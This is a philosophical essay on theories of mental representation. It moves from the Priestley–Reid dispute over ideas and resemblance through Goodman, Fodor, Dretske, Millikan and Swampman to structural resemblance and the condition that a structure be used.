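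The example of the plucked string also involves structural resemblance. A harder stroke gives a louder sound, so someone in the next room can tell which of two strokes was harder. Differences among the sounds correspond to differences among the strokes, although no sound is like a stroke. Priestley's example therefore shows that a cause and its effect need no first-order resemblance, but not what anyone could learn about a cause from its effect if structural resemblance were missing as well.

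### Causing an idea and being what it stands for

In Locke's theory, ideas represented objects and were also a stage in the causal process of perception. Tapper (1987), in *Priestley's Metaphysics*, argues that Priestley defended the causal process and seems to have assumed that this was enough to account for representation as well. As Tapper reads the dispute, Reid claimed that an idea cannot represent an object without resembling it, but Priestley answered as if Reid had claimed that an object cannot cause an idea without resembling it.

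The plucked string shows that a cause need not resemble its effect, but it does not show what would make the effect stand for its cause. The sound carries information about the stroke that produced it, but it cannot misrepresent that stroke, just as smoke cannot misrepresent a fire.

Priestley had some excuse for reading Reid this way, because the *Inquiry* also contains an argument about causes. Reid wrote that sensations and perceptions come to us "by means unknown", and Tapper takes him to mean that nobody can know that objects cause ideas without knowing how. The regular correspondence between objects and ideas is a reasonable answer to that argument, because a physician can know that a poison kills before anyone discovers how.

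On a more generous reading, Priestley's explanation of what philosophers meant by an "image" may have been that an idea represents an object simply because the object regularly produces it. That would make him an early defender of a causal account of representation, the view that a state represents what reliably causes it or what it carries information about. But if he held this view, he stated it without arguing for it. Perceiving a table depends on light, the eye and the nerves as well as on the table, and he didn't give a rule, as later causal accounts had to, for choosing the table from among these causes.

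Such an idea may also convey little about its object. If ideas represent bodies only as their causes, we are all in the position of Reid's blind man, who can think of "whatever produces this feeling" but not of what a hard body is like in itself. Priestley could hope that association would build the richer notion out of many sensations, but the example of the string and its sound does not show how.

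Priestley's remark about the mind's power "to perceive, or be affected by" vibrations can be read in two ways. If the mind perceives its vibrations, it needs something like the inner eyes that Descartes had ridiculed. Reid made a similar point when he offered to explain how the mind perceives the most distant objects, if anyone could first explain how it perceives images in the brain. If vibrations only affect the mind, it does not need inner eyes, but then Priestley has only described another effect without explaining why that effect is about anything.

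### The charge that Reid makes matter useless

Reid had complained that the theory of ideas leads to Berkeley's denial of matter. Priestley also argued that Reid's own view leads there more directly, and cited several passages from the *Inquiry* as evidence. In one, Reid says that the gulf between mind and body leaves "no handle by which one may lay hold of the other". In another, he says that his mind is an unextended and indivisible substance, and infers that nothing in it can resemble extension.

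Reid usually presented the unlikeness of sensations and bodies as something that anyone could observe by paying attention, but in this second passage, as Tapper notes, he derived it from his belief about what minds are. A reader who does not share that belief has only the observation as a reason to accept the unlikeness.

Priestley's argument can be set out in steps:

1. Mind and body, as Reid describes them, have no property in common.
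2. Things with no property in common cannot act on each other.
3. So bodies do not produce our sensations.
4. God must therefore produce them directly whenever bodies are suitably placed. This view is called occasionalism, because bodies only provide the occasions on which God acts.
5. But then we would have exactly the same sensations if there were no bodies.
6. A wise God creates nothing superfluous.
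7. Therefore there are no bodies, as Berkeley held.

Even if Reid had accepted occasionalism, he could have rejected the last step. Priestley believed in bodies because they explain our ideas, so for him a body that explained nothing would be superfluous. Reid thought that belief in bodies was natural and needed no such justification. He could also have replied that people are poor judges of what God would find superfluous. The second premise is more interesting, because Priestley himself seems to have contradicted it.

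### What a cause and its effect must have in common

Priestley said, in defending ideas, that nobody can tell how the nerves and brain act on the mind, but that this is no reason to deny that they do. But he also asked, in attacking Reid, "how can any thing act upon another but by means of some common property?" He appears to excuse himself from explaining how body acts on mind while refusing Reid the same excuse.

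Tapper thinks the two statements are compatible. In his reconstruction, Priestley distinguished not knowing the mechanism from knowing that there cannot be one. Nobody in 1774 could explain in detail how the brain works, but a mechanism might still exist, so regular correspondence could be evidence of causation. If matter and spirit share no property, however, no mechanism could connect them, and no correspondence between them could be causal. The string example fits this reconstruction well, because the stroke we see does not resemble the sound we hear, but the plectrum, the string and the air are all matter in motion.

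This removes the contradiction but leaves Priestley with a difficulty, which Tapper also identifies. In the *Examination*, Priestley claimed that correspondences prove that objects cause ideas, while trying to stay neutral on whether the mind is material. His own principle ruled out that neutrality, because it implies that if objects are material and ideas are not, objects cannot cause ideas, however regularly the two go together. He could have allowed for causation by holding that everything is mental, as Berkeley did, but he had already rejected that view as too complicated, so his remaining option was to hold that ideas are material.

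Priestley took this course over the next three years. He had worried about the union of soul and body since he was young, when he suspected that either the material or the immaterial part of the universe was superfluous. By his own account, he first seriously doubted the existence of a separate soul while writing the *Examination*. In 1775 he suggested that the brain might think, and in *Disquisitions relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777) he argued at length that it does. By then he also argued that Newton's rules of reasoning forbade adding a soul that explained nothing, and that matter, which he now understood in terms of powers of attraction and repulsion, was active enough to think.

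The demand for a common property remained vague. Some philosophers tried to meet it by giving the soul extension, so that soul and body would both occupy space. Priestley replied that extension is not enough, because empty space also has extension, yet space and matter do not act on each other. The common property therefore has to be of the right kind. Tapper finds that the book does little to explain what the difficulty about interaction is.

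Materialism also gives a reason to reject Berkeley's claim that an idea can be like nothing but an idea. If ideas are vibrations in the brain, they have size, speed and position, and they can share these properties with things outside the head. Tapper concludes that Priestley must have meant that ideas and objects differ in their qualities or arrangement, because he could no longer say that they were different kinds of substance. In that case, someone would have to find out how the vibrations are arranged before saying that they resemble nothing in the object, and introspection could not settle the matter. A sensation that feels as if it has no parts might still be a process with many parts, and Reid could rule this out only by insisting that a sensation is nothing more than we feel it to be.

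### Reid's reply

Reid disagreed with Priestley about what regular correspondence can prove. In the *Inquiry*, he suggested that natural causes would be better called natural signs, since observation shows only that one event constantly follows another. Tapper quotes him as saying that in nature "we neither perceive the agent nor the power, but the change only". Reid thought that real power belonged to agents and that the agent behind physical events was supernatural. So in his *Essays* of 1785, he wrote that philosophers had no good reason to call impressions on the body the efficient cause of perception, meaning what really produces it. He also saw no reason to suppose that the mind receives impressions similar to those on the body.

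The plucked string is therefore a weaker objection to Reid than Priestley expected. Reid could agree that the sound always follows the stroke, but add that nobody observes a power in the stroke that produces it. He could say the same about tables and sensations. His reason would not depend on unlikeness, since it applies equally to one billiard ball striking another. But this makes Priestley's charge of occasionalism partly fair, because Reid did deny that matter has real power, although he never doubted that minds can move bodies.

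Reid did not publish a full answer to Priestley's *Examination*. According to Wood, Priestley wrote to Reid, Beattie and Oswald in April 1774 to warn that he was going to criticise them, and only Reid did not reply. After the *Examination* appeared, Reid told the philosopher Richard Price that he had decided to leave Priestley alone, and described him as "very lame in Abstract Reasoning". Reid reviewed Priestley's edition of Hartley anonymously, and Wood says he worked some replies to the *Examination* into his later *Essays*. In the *Essays*, Reid named Hartley and Priestley as recent defenders of the old doctrine that all knowledge begins in the senses.

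Reid wrote much more in private. Tapper (2002), in *Reid and Priestley on Method and the Mind*, counts seven manuscripts on Priestley's materialism, which fill 77 pages in a modern edition. The longest, "Some Observations on the Modern System of Materialism", grew out of talks that Reid probably gave to the Glasgow Literary Society in the early 1780s. Its criticism of Priestley's method bears on the dispute about ideas. Newton's first rule allows only causes that are both true and sufficient to explain the appearances, and Reid noticed that Priestley's version left out the word "true". Without it, he argued, any ingenious guess that fits the facts would pass as a discovery. This objection applies to Priestley's theory of vibrations and to his defence of the external world as the easiest hypothesis.

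More than half of the manuscript, however, concerns the nature of matter. Reid defended the view that matter is inert, and thought Priestley's account of it as active was conjecture. He did not discuss the correspondence between mental events and brain events, and he said little there or in the other papers about how an immaterial mind and a body could interact. In a later manuscript, he explained that he had not meant to settle whether the soul is material, only to remove the support Priestley drew from his theory of matter. Tapper suggests that Priestley could have turned the missing word to his own advantage. Everyone agrees that brains exist, so the brain is a better candidate for a "true" cause of thought than a soul that nobody has observed. And if matter is as powerless as Reid said, bodies cannot act on minds at all, which is what Priestley had accused him of believing.

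### Two accounts of the same feeling

Suppose a person presses a hand against a table, has a certain feeling, and thinks that the table is hard. Reid and Priestley agree that the feeling is nothing like the hardness but can still inform the person about the table. They also agree that nobody could have worked out the connection in advance. In 1775 Priestley wrote that our ideas of things are "exceedingly different" from any effect we could have guessed those things would have on us. Reid likewise thought that nobody could reason from the feeling to hardness.

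Reid and Priestley disagreed about what a person touching a table perceives. Reid thought the person perceives the table directly, and the feeling is a sign that prompts the thought of hardness. Priestley thought the person is directly aware of an idea, and the table is the most likely explanation of it. So Priestley had to treat the external world as a hypothesis, while Reid thought he could start from it. A causal connection does not settle which of them is right, since a table could cause either a direct perception of it or an idea of it.

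Reid said that the mind's constitution, which he attributed to God, makes this feeling suggest hardness, and he did not try to explain the connection further. Priestley instead looked for an explanation in nerves, vibrations and association, which gave later researchers something to investigate. He could trace the process from the table to a vibration in the brain, but he did not say what makes that vibration an idea of the table rather than of the nerve that carried it.

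## Logical arguments against likeness alone and causation alone

Twentieth-century philosophers used counterexamples to test whether likeness is necessary or sufficient for representation. They tested causation, which Priestley had thought sufficient, in the same way. Since the 1970s, though, most of the debate about causation has been over whether causes can determine that a state represents one thing rather than another.

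### Goodman's case against likeness

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman opened *Languages of Art* (1968) by attacking the view that one thing depicts another if and only if it resembles it. Barnes (2006), in *Resemblance as Repleteness*, lists four of his objections:

- Everything resembles itself as closely as possible, but few things represent themselves. In logical terms, resemblance is reflexive and representation is not.
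- If a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, the Duke resembles the portrait just as much, yet he does not represent it. Resemblance is symmetric and representation is not.
- Two cars off the same assembly line are almost exactly alike, and neither represents the other.
- Constable's painting of Marlborough Castle is more like other paintings than it is like a castle, but it represents the castle.

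Blumson (2014), in *Resemblance and Representation*, explains why defenders of likeness can't avoid the problem by specifying the respect that matters, such as colour. Everything has the same colour as itself, and if one pea matches another in colour, the second matches the first. The same is true of any shared property and of an exact match in structure. Goodman concluded that a picture has to stand for its object, and that no amount of likeness can make it do so.

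He also doubted that anyone could say what a complete likeness would copy. A painter's sitter is a man, a fiddler, a friend and a swarm of atoms, and no canvas can copy all of these. A likeness must therefore be a likeness in some respect, which makes it hard to say what requiring resemblance amounts to. Blumson shows that this depends on what counts as a property. If every description picks out a property, the *Mona Lisa* and the woman who sat for it share the property of being either that painting or that woman. By the same reasoning, everything resembles everything, so representation always involves resemblance, but only trivially. If only the properties science recognises count, it is difficult to name one that a flat, rectangular panel shares with a woman. The same problem affects Reid's claim that a feeling has no resemblance to hardness, which is false on the generous view of properties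 and needs a list of the relevant ones on the strict view.

### Contents that nothing looks like

Some thoughts are about things that have no appearance. A farmer can think that there is no cow in the field. A picture of the empty field can't express this thought by resemblance alone, because it looks just as much like a field with no horse. Drawing a cow and crossing it out works only for people who already know what the cross means. Justice has no appearance either. A statue of a blindfolded woman holding scales resembles a woman, and people have to learn that she stands for justice. Blumson makes the same point about the Soviet flag, which depicts a hammer and a sickle but arguably represents the Soviet Union only by convention.

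Unicorns raise a different difficulty for likeness, because resemblance holds between two things and there is no unicorn for a picture to resemble. Goodman (1984) accepted that, strictly speaking, the unicorn tapestries in the Cloisters, a New York museum, do not depict a unicorn. He called them "unicorn-pictures", which are a kind of picture as desks are a kind of furniture. But a defender of likeness can answer that the tapestries show how a unicorn would look if there were one, or that their parts resemble horses and horns, much as Hume put together his city of gold and rubies from things he had seen. Unicorns also raise a difficulty for a causal account, since there are no unicorns to cause thoughts about them.

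Absence and justice are therefore the better counterexamples. They show that a state can represent something without any first-order resemblance to it. But what people perceive by touch or sight does have a feel or a look, so someone could still hold that perceptions must resemble their objects and that more abstract thoughts get their content in another way.

### Likeness as one condition among several

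The best reply to Goodman is that likeness alone was never meant to be sufficient for depiction. On one version that Blumson discusses, a thing depicts another if it both resembles it and represents it. This excludes the Duke and the cars, since neither the Duke nor a car represents anything. But the phrase "this phrase" represents itself and, like everything, resembles itself, yet it is not a picture of itself, because the resemblance has nothing to do with how it represents. A stricter version therefore requires that a picture represent its object *because* it resembles that object. Blumson thinks this version classifies the cases correctly but explains little until someone says how the resemblance contributes to the representation.

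The intentions of the people who make and use a picture can help explain why it stands for its object. A painter can intend viewers to notice a likeness and so think of the sitter. Nobody intends a sensation or a pattern of firing in the brain to be a picture, so a defender of likeness in the mind has to find something else that makes the state stand for its object. Barnes gives likeness a smaller role, holding that resemblance is not what makes a picture a depiction. A Goya portrait and a Gerald Scarfe caricature are both depictions, though the portrait resembles its sitter more closely because it has more features that contribute to the likeness.

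Causation can settle some cases that likeness leaves open. In a 1977 paper that helped to revive the causal account, the philosopher Dennis Stampe considered a photograph of a woman named Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe held that the photograph is of Judy rather than Trudy because only Judy played the right part in producing it. It would be a photograph of Judy even if it looked little like her.

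### Cows, and horses on dark nights

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents cows if and only if cows are what cause it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this theory makes misrepresentation impossible. Suppose a state occurs in a farmer's brain when he sees a cow.

1. Cows cause the state, so it seems to represent a cow.
2. One dark night, a horse causes it. Anyone would say that the farmer has mistaken the horse for a cow.
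3. But on the simple theory, a state represents whatever causes it, and horses on dark nights are now among its causes.
4. So the state represents "a cow or a horse on a dark night".
5. The animal in the field is a horse on a dark night. The state is therefore accurate, and the farmer has made no mistake.

The same reasoning would turn every error into a truth. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for an "or" statement. Confusable animals are only one source of the problem, since a drug, an electrode or the question "Which animal moos?" might also cause the state.

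Probability does not solve the problem. Suppose that a state *R* represents whatever it makes most probable. The rules of probability guarantee that

*P*(cow or horse | *R*) ≥ *P*(cow | *R*),

so "cow or horse" always does at least as well as "cow". Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds that a brain state's strongest correlations are usually with other brain states. An animal may also rely on a signal that makes a predator only slightly more likely, because ignoring it could be fatal. Nor does the amount of information in a state reveal whether it is mistaken. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right, although the wearer's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

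A separate difficulty is that the cow is only one of several causes of the farmer's state. The cow reflects light, the light forms a pattern on his retina, and the pattern leads to the state. Why does the state represent the cow and not the light or the retinal pattern? This is called the distance problem, or distality problem. Choosing the cause that correlates best with the state would give the wrong answer, because a convincing model of a cow could produce the same light and retinal pattern. Yet the farmer walks towards the cow to milk it, and would not do that if he represented only a pattern in his own eye.

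A solution to one problem may not solve the other. Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, just as a tree's rings give its age only if the weather has been normal. Requiring good daylight removes the horse from the list of causes, but the light and retinal activity through which cows affect the farmer remain on it. Fodor also asked why the state should keep its daytime meaning after dark, when its causes are different. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat solving both problems at once as a further challenge, which they call "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities.

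### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he developed in books of 1987 and 1990, starts from the thought that mistakes depend on successes. Horses on dark nights trigger the farmer's state only because they look like cows and cows trigger it. If cows stopped triggering it, horses would stop too. But if the farmer learned to recognise horses in the dark, cows would go on triggering it as before. Because the dependence runs in only one direction, Fodor called it asymmetric. On his theory, a state represents cows if it meets three conditions:

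1. It is a law that cows cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because cows do, and the link from cows does not depend on those other links in return.
3. This dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of one link having come before another.

The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food. Once the training is over, the bell makes the dog salivate without food.

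The theory gives a neat answer to the disjunction problem, but it has trouble explaining how a state can represent a distant object rather than something closer in the causal chain. Suppose that cows trigger the state only through a single retinal pattern. If cows changed their appearance, they would no longer trigger the state, although the pattern still would. If the pattern stopped triggering the state, cows would stop as well. The link from cows therefore depends on the link from the pattern and not the other way round, so by Fodor's conditions the state represents the pattern. Actual cows produce many different patterns, as well as sounds and smells. No single pattern is then basic, but the link from cows isn't basic either, because the links from the patterns could survive without it, so the conditions assign the state no content.

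Another objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that an electrode in the right place could trigger the state whether or not cows do, which would violate the second condition. Since electrodes or drugs could probably trigger almost any brain state, few states would meet it. Critics have also asked what makes the dependence hold. The natural explanation is that the state means "cow" and the farmer mistakes the horse for a cow. But the dependence was supposed to explain why the state means "cow", so Fodor could not use that explanation without arguing in a circle.

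### Dretske on the job of indicating

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state *R* indicates a condition *C* when *C* actually holds and, given certain background conditions, *P*(*C* | *R*) = 1. Nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, because a state does not indicate a cow if there is no cow.

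In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thing can have a function without performing it. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for that effect. So a state whose function is to indicate cows misrepresents when a horse triggers it. Functions can also determine which of a state's causes it represents. The height of mercury in a simple thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, but it represents temperature because that is what people use the device to measure.

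It is hard to say exactly what the job is. Dretske's example was an ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets. The magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which takes it down into sediment with little oxygen, where it thrives. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacterium, it swims up towards oxygen and dies. The bacterium has misrepresented where the safe water is if the magnets' job is to indicate places without oxygen. But their job might equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they have done it perfectly. The bacterium's evolutionary history does not clearly settle which description is right, since the magnets helped the bacterium avoid oxygen only by responding to the field.

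This is the distance problem again. Dretske answered that a creature has determinate representations only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing. Such a creature can always add to the nearby cues it uses, while the distant thing they signal stays the same. Critics dispute whether this singles out the distant thing as what is represented. Dretske's answer also seems to imply that inborn perception cannot misrepresent anything.

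In an earlier book (1981), Dretske had suggested that a state gets its content during training and that errors are possible once training ends. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end, and that if a horse had appeared on a dark night during training, it would have triggered the state too. So the state's content may have been "cow or horse on a dark night" all along. It would be circular to say that the teacher meant cows, because the content of the teacher's thoughts also needs explaining.

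### Millikan on the system that uses the sign

Ruth Millikan looked instead at what happens after a state occurs. On her account, one system produces a sign and another, the consumer, responds to it. The sign's content is the condition that explains how such responses helped the consumer's ancestors survive. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run up trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third, which makes sense if the calls warn of leopards, eagles and snakes respectively.

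Millikan's theory does not require a sign to be right most of the time. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. The slap represents danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that diving saved enough beavers in the past. Under Dretske's strict definition, such an unreliable signal would not indicate danger. Millikan's theory can also explain why the slap represents a distant predator rather than the pattern the predator casts on a beaver's retina, since the predator is what diving protected beavers from.

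Shea objects that brains rarely contain a separate consumer. Many neural circuits carry signals forwards, backwards and sideways at once, with no single part that takes in signs and produces behaviour. Millikan's account therefore works best for signals between animals, or for simple creatures with one system for seeing and another for acting.

### The frog, the fly and the pellet

Frogs are a standard test case for theories of representation. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are often flies, but the frog may also snap at a pellet flicked past it. The frog has made a mistake if the state that triggers its tongue represents a fly or food, but not if the state represents only something small, dark and moving.

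Fodor used the frog to argue against theories that rely on natural selection. He imagined a pond in which all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. Frogs there did well by snapping at flies, but this was the same behaviour as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Selection therefore does not favour one description of what the detector is for. Even in a pond with pellets, the detector was useful because it responded to a moving speck, which led to a catch and then a meal. Any of these steps could count as its function.

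Millikan's account implies that the state represents food, because the system that uses the state has the function of feeding the frog. The pellet therefore causes a misrepresentation. The philosopher Karen Neander objected that a diseased fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow next to it, so the content might have to be "healthy food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the visual system could not have had the function of detecting disease or crows, because nothing reaching the frog's eye carried information about them.

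Paul Pietroski's story is harder to answer. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place free of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly approach a red flag planted in the middle of a pack of them. Pietroski thought the state obviously represents red. Millikan accepted the consequence of her theory, arguing that what a state represents may differ from what triggers it. Otherwise, she argued, a tortoise could not represent something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

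Neander's own theory is closer to Dretske's. She held that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured frogs for detecting it. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red. The frog is not wrong about the pellet, but frogs with brain damage in the thalamus are wrong when they snap at an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. Neander answered the distance problem by pointing out that selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse.

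Others have proposed "a fly" or "small, dark, moving food", and a few, such as Daniel Dennett, think there is no need to choose. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has found a convincing answer. Still, appealing to function narrows the range of possible answers a good deal. Millikan and Neander both have reasons to exclude the retinal pattern and the experimenter's hand, which a simple causal theory would allow.

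### Swampman and functions acquired by learning

If content depends on past selection or learning, a creature without a past should have no thoughts. Donald Davidson described such a creature in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, "seems to recognize my friends", moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy. Nobody notices anything wrong. Davidson denied that the replica could recognise his friends.

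Swampman's eyes and brain have no history of selection, so on Millikan's account they have no functions, his brain states have no content, and he does not think that he is leaving a swamp. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe. Fodor's theory does not have this result, because asymmetric dependence concerns what would trigger a state now, whatever its history.

Millikan and Neander replied that the intuition is mistaken, just as people in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, although there could never have been any. David Papineau instead allowed that Swampman might have thoughts, but argued that a theory of how representation works in the actual world need not cover him. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up trying to say what representation really is. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that dismissing the case as fiction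 does not work, because a similar objection can be made with real organisms.

Shea thinks researchers credit an organism with representations to explain how it manages to act successfully. When Swampman first appears, he has not yet done anything, and it is unclear what would count as success for him. There is nothing for content to explain, so it does no harm to say that he has none. But Shea thinks this changes quickly, without any evolution. Once Swampman has reached for food, eaten it, and become more likely to reach for food in the same way again, feedback has preserved that behaviour over others, which gives it a function.

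Dretske described a process of this kind in 1988. An animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates that there is a peanut on the right. This information explains why the habit formed, so it becomes the content of the internal state that produces the habit. Shea extends the idea to other kinds of learning from feedback and to behaviour that helps an organism stay alive. He also requires that the system produce the outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and that its internal states have relations to the world that the system can use. Some critics think these conditions count too many systems as having representations. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both cold and darkness barely meets the condition about inputs, but it does meet it.

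Millikan had another way to account for learned states. In Shea's illustration, a baby named Zeb has an evolved mechanism for keeping track of individual faces. When Zeb learns the face of his father, Abe, the new state takes on the mechanism's purpose, in this case tracking Abe. Shea thinks this works only when the mechanism has such a specific purpose. Someone might use a general ability to find patterns in sound to learn the song of a loon, a water bird. The purpose of finding patterns does not settle whether the new state should track loons, one particular loon or just the sound.

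Landau and Keren apply Shea's reply to artificial neural networks, which have no evolutionary history but do learn. Training preserves the weights that reduce error, so it could give functions to a network's internal states. But Fodor's objection about the learning period applies here too, and the functions may not be the ones researchers have in mind. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A state that responds to any animal on grass would reduce the error as much as one that responds to cows, so the feedback from training would not distinguish them.

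### What the arguments refute

Goodman's points about symmetry, self-likeness and the assembly line refute the claim that likeness is sufficient for representation, but they don't settle whether it is necessary. The examples of absence and justice show that first-order resemblance is not necessary for every kind of representation, though it might still be necessary for perception or pictures. The example of the twins counts against the claim that likeness determines which thing a state represents.

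Bare causation is not sufficient either, as the example of smoke showed. The disjunction and distance problems show that it does not fix a determinate content. Nor does a representation always have to be caused by what it represents. Millikan points out that thoughts about tomorrow are never caused by tomorrow. Functions make error possible, but the frog example shows that they may still leave the content unsettled. The Swampman case counts only against the claim that a history is necessary, and only for those who are confident that Swampman thinks.

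All of these results concern likeness or causation alone, so a theory can still use both. Neander's theory, for example, includes the causal condition and also requires similarities among perceptual states to match similarities among the things they represent.

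## Structural resemblance and the condition that it be used

Reid's comparison did not test structural resemblance. An electronic thermometer is a simple example. It turns a room's temperature into a voltage, which is neither hot nor cold. But if a hotter room always produces a higher voltage, the order of the voltages matches the order of the temperatures.

### Four voltages and four temperatures

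Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that follows Shea's. Take a set of vehicles with a relation *R* among them, and a set of things with a relation *S* among them. The two sets correspond structurally if there is a function *f* that assigns one of the things to each vehicle, leaves none of the things out, and meets this condition for all vehicles *v* and *w*:

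*R*(*v*, *w*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*w*))

A vehicle's image is the thing that *f* assigns to it. So *R* holds between two vehicles exactly when *S* holds between their images. *R* and *S* can be different relations. On a road map both are spatial, but in the thermometer *R* is "higher voltage than" and *S* is "hotter than".

Suppose the thermometer produces 1, 2, 3 or 4 volts, and the temperatures are 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair each voltage with a different temperature, but only one preserves order. The highest voltage must go with the highest temperature because it is higher than the other three, and the same reasoning determines the other pairs. Swapping the temperatures paired with 2 V and 3 V would break this order, since 3 V is higher than 2 V but 20 °C is not hotter than 30 °C.

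How close the match must be depends on which relations it has to preserve. Voltages of 1, 2, 3 and 9 would preserve the order of the temperatures just as well, but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

### Newman's objection

"Higher voltage than" is an obvious relation to choose, but nothing in the definition requires it. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Four voltages form 16 ordered pairs, counting the pairs of a voltage with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among them. Take this scrambled assignment:

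1 V → 30 °C, 2 V → 10 °C, 3 V → 40 °C, 4 V → 20 °C

Now let *R* be the set of pairs (3, 1), (3, 4), (3, 2), (1, 4), (1, 2) and (4, 2). This relation has no ordinary name, but it holds between two voltages exactly when the first is assigned a higher temperature than the second. The scrambled assignment therefore meets the definition. We can build such a relation for any assignment, so all 24 qualify.

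In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if all we know is that some relation with a certain structure holds among physical things, we know hardly more than how many things there are, because such a relation always exists given enough things. Russell admitted in a letter that Newman was right. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites Newman as an early source of the worry that structural correspondences are too easy to find. If correspondence were enough for representation, almost any structure would represent almost anything.

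Allowing only natural relations, such as "higher than", rules out the scrambled assignment but leaves two problems. First, even a perfect match may leave open what the vehicles are about. The order of the voltages also matches the order of four people by age, or of four cities by population. Second, it may leave open which vehicle stands for which thing, because some structures fit their objects in several ways. If four points lie on a ring and the only relation is "next to", 8 of the 24 assignments preserve it, because the ring can turn or flip over without changing which points are next to each other.

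### Adding a condition of use

The American philosopher Robert Cummins held in a 1996 book that a structure represents everything that shares its structure. Use fixes the structure's target, which is the thing a system applies it to on a given occasion. A chess program, for example, keeps a description of the current position. If the description fits some other position instead, the program has made an error, because the description's content differs from its target. Cummins can thus explain misrepresentation without making content depend on causes. Critics object that content that includes everything with the same structure is too indefinite to explain what a system does.

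Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who wrote of "second-order resemblance", instead used behaviour to narrow down the content. On their account, the resemblance must shape how the system is disposed to behave towards the things represented. A thermostat's states match many series besides temperatures, but they control a furnace, and this links them to temperature.

Shea is more specific about what using a structure involves. Williams, who applies Shea's idea to correspondences found in language models, divides it into two questions. The first is whether later processing responds to the relations among the vehicles. In one of Shea's examples, the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to match a relation among things nearby. The colours represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. The second question is whether success at a task depends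 on the match with these particular things. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances among its own patterns, the match with the asteroids would not help to explain how the frog catches prey.

Two heating controllers show what the condition of use adds to the voltage example. Both should keep a greenhouse at 30 °C.

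- Controller A has four separate switches, one for each voltage, and each switch turns the heater to a suitable level. If an engineer scrambled the voltages as above and reconnected the switches to suit, A would work as well as before.
- Controller B subtracts the present voltage from the voltage for 30 °C, and heats in proportion to any positive result. With the original voltages, a greenhouse at 10 °C gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the heater runs. With the scrambled ones, it gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the heater stays off and the plants freeze.

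Only controller B uses a relation among its voltages. This also answers Newman's objection, at least for B. There are still 65,536 relations among the voltages, but the subtraction depends on the differences in size between them, not on the relation that fits the scrambled assignment. The voltages also match the populations of four cities, but the plants' survival depends on the match with temperature. The answer therefore requires both structure and use.

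### Success that rises and falls with the match

If a system depends on a structural resemblance, it should perform better when the resemblance improves and worse when it degrades. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, made this a causal claim using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On that account, *X* causes *Y* if, in some circumstances, intervening on *X* alone would change *Y*. Here *X* is the degree of similarity between vehicle and target, and *Y* is how well the system performs.

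Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined an experiment on a rat that has learned a maze. The rat's map of the maze consists of patterns of joint activity among place cells, brain cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular location. An experimenter distorts these patterns so that they match the maze less well. If the rat uses the match, it should get worse at finding food, roughly in proportion to the distortion. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski added that a closer match helps only up to a point, because a map that copied every pebble would take too long to use, and an inner model that fits past experience too closely predicts badly.

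Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argued that a rat's success in a maze depends on how well the map in its brain matches the maze, whichever of the two an experimenter changes. They were replying to the objection that only the brain's structure might matter, since an experimenter can alter the match only by altering the brain or the maze. Changing the brain, they replied, changes what the rat does, but not necessarily how well it does. If the experimenter distorts the map and then rebuilds the maze to fit, the rat behaves differently and still finds the food.

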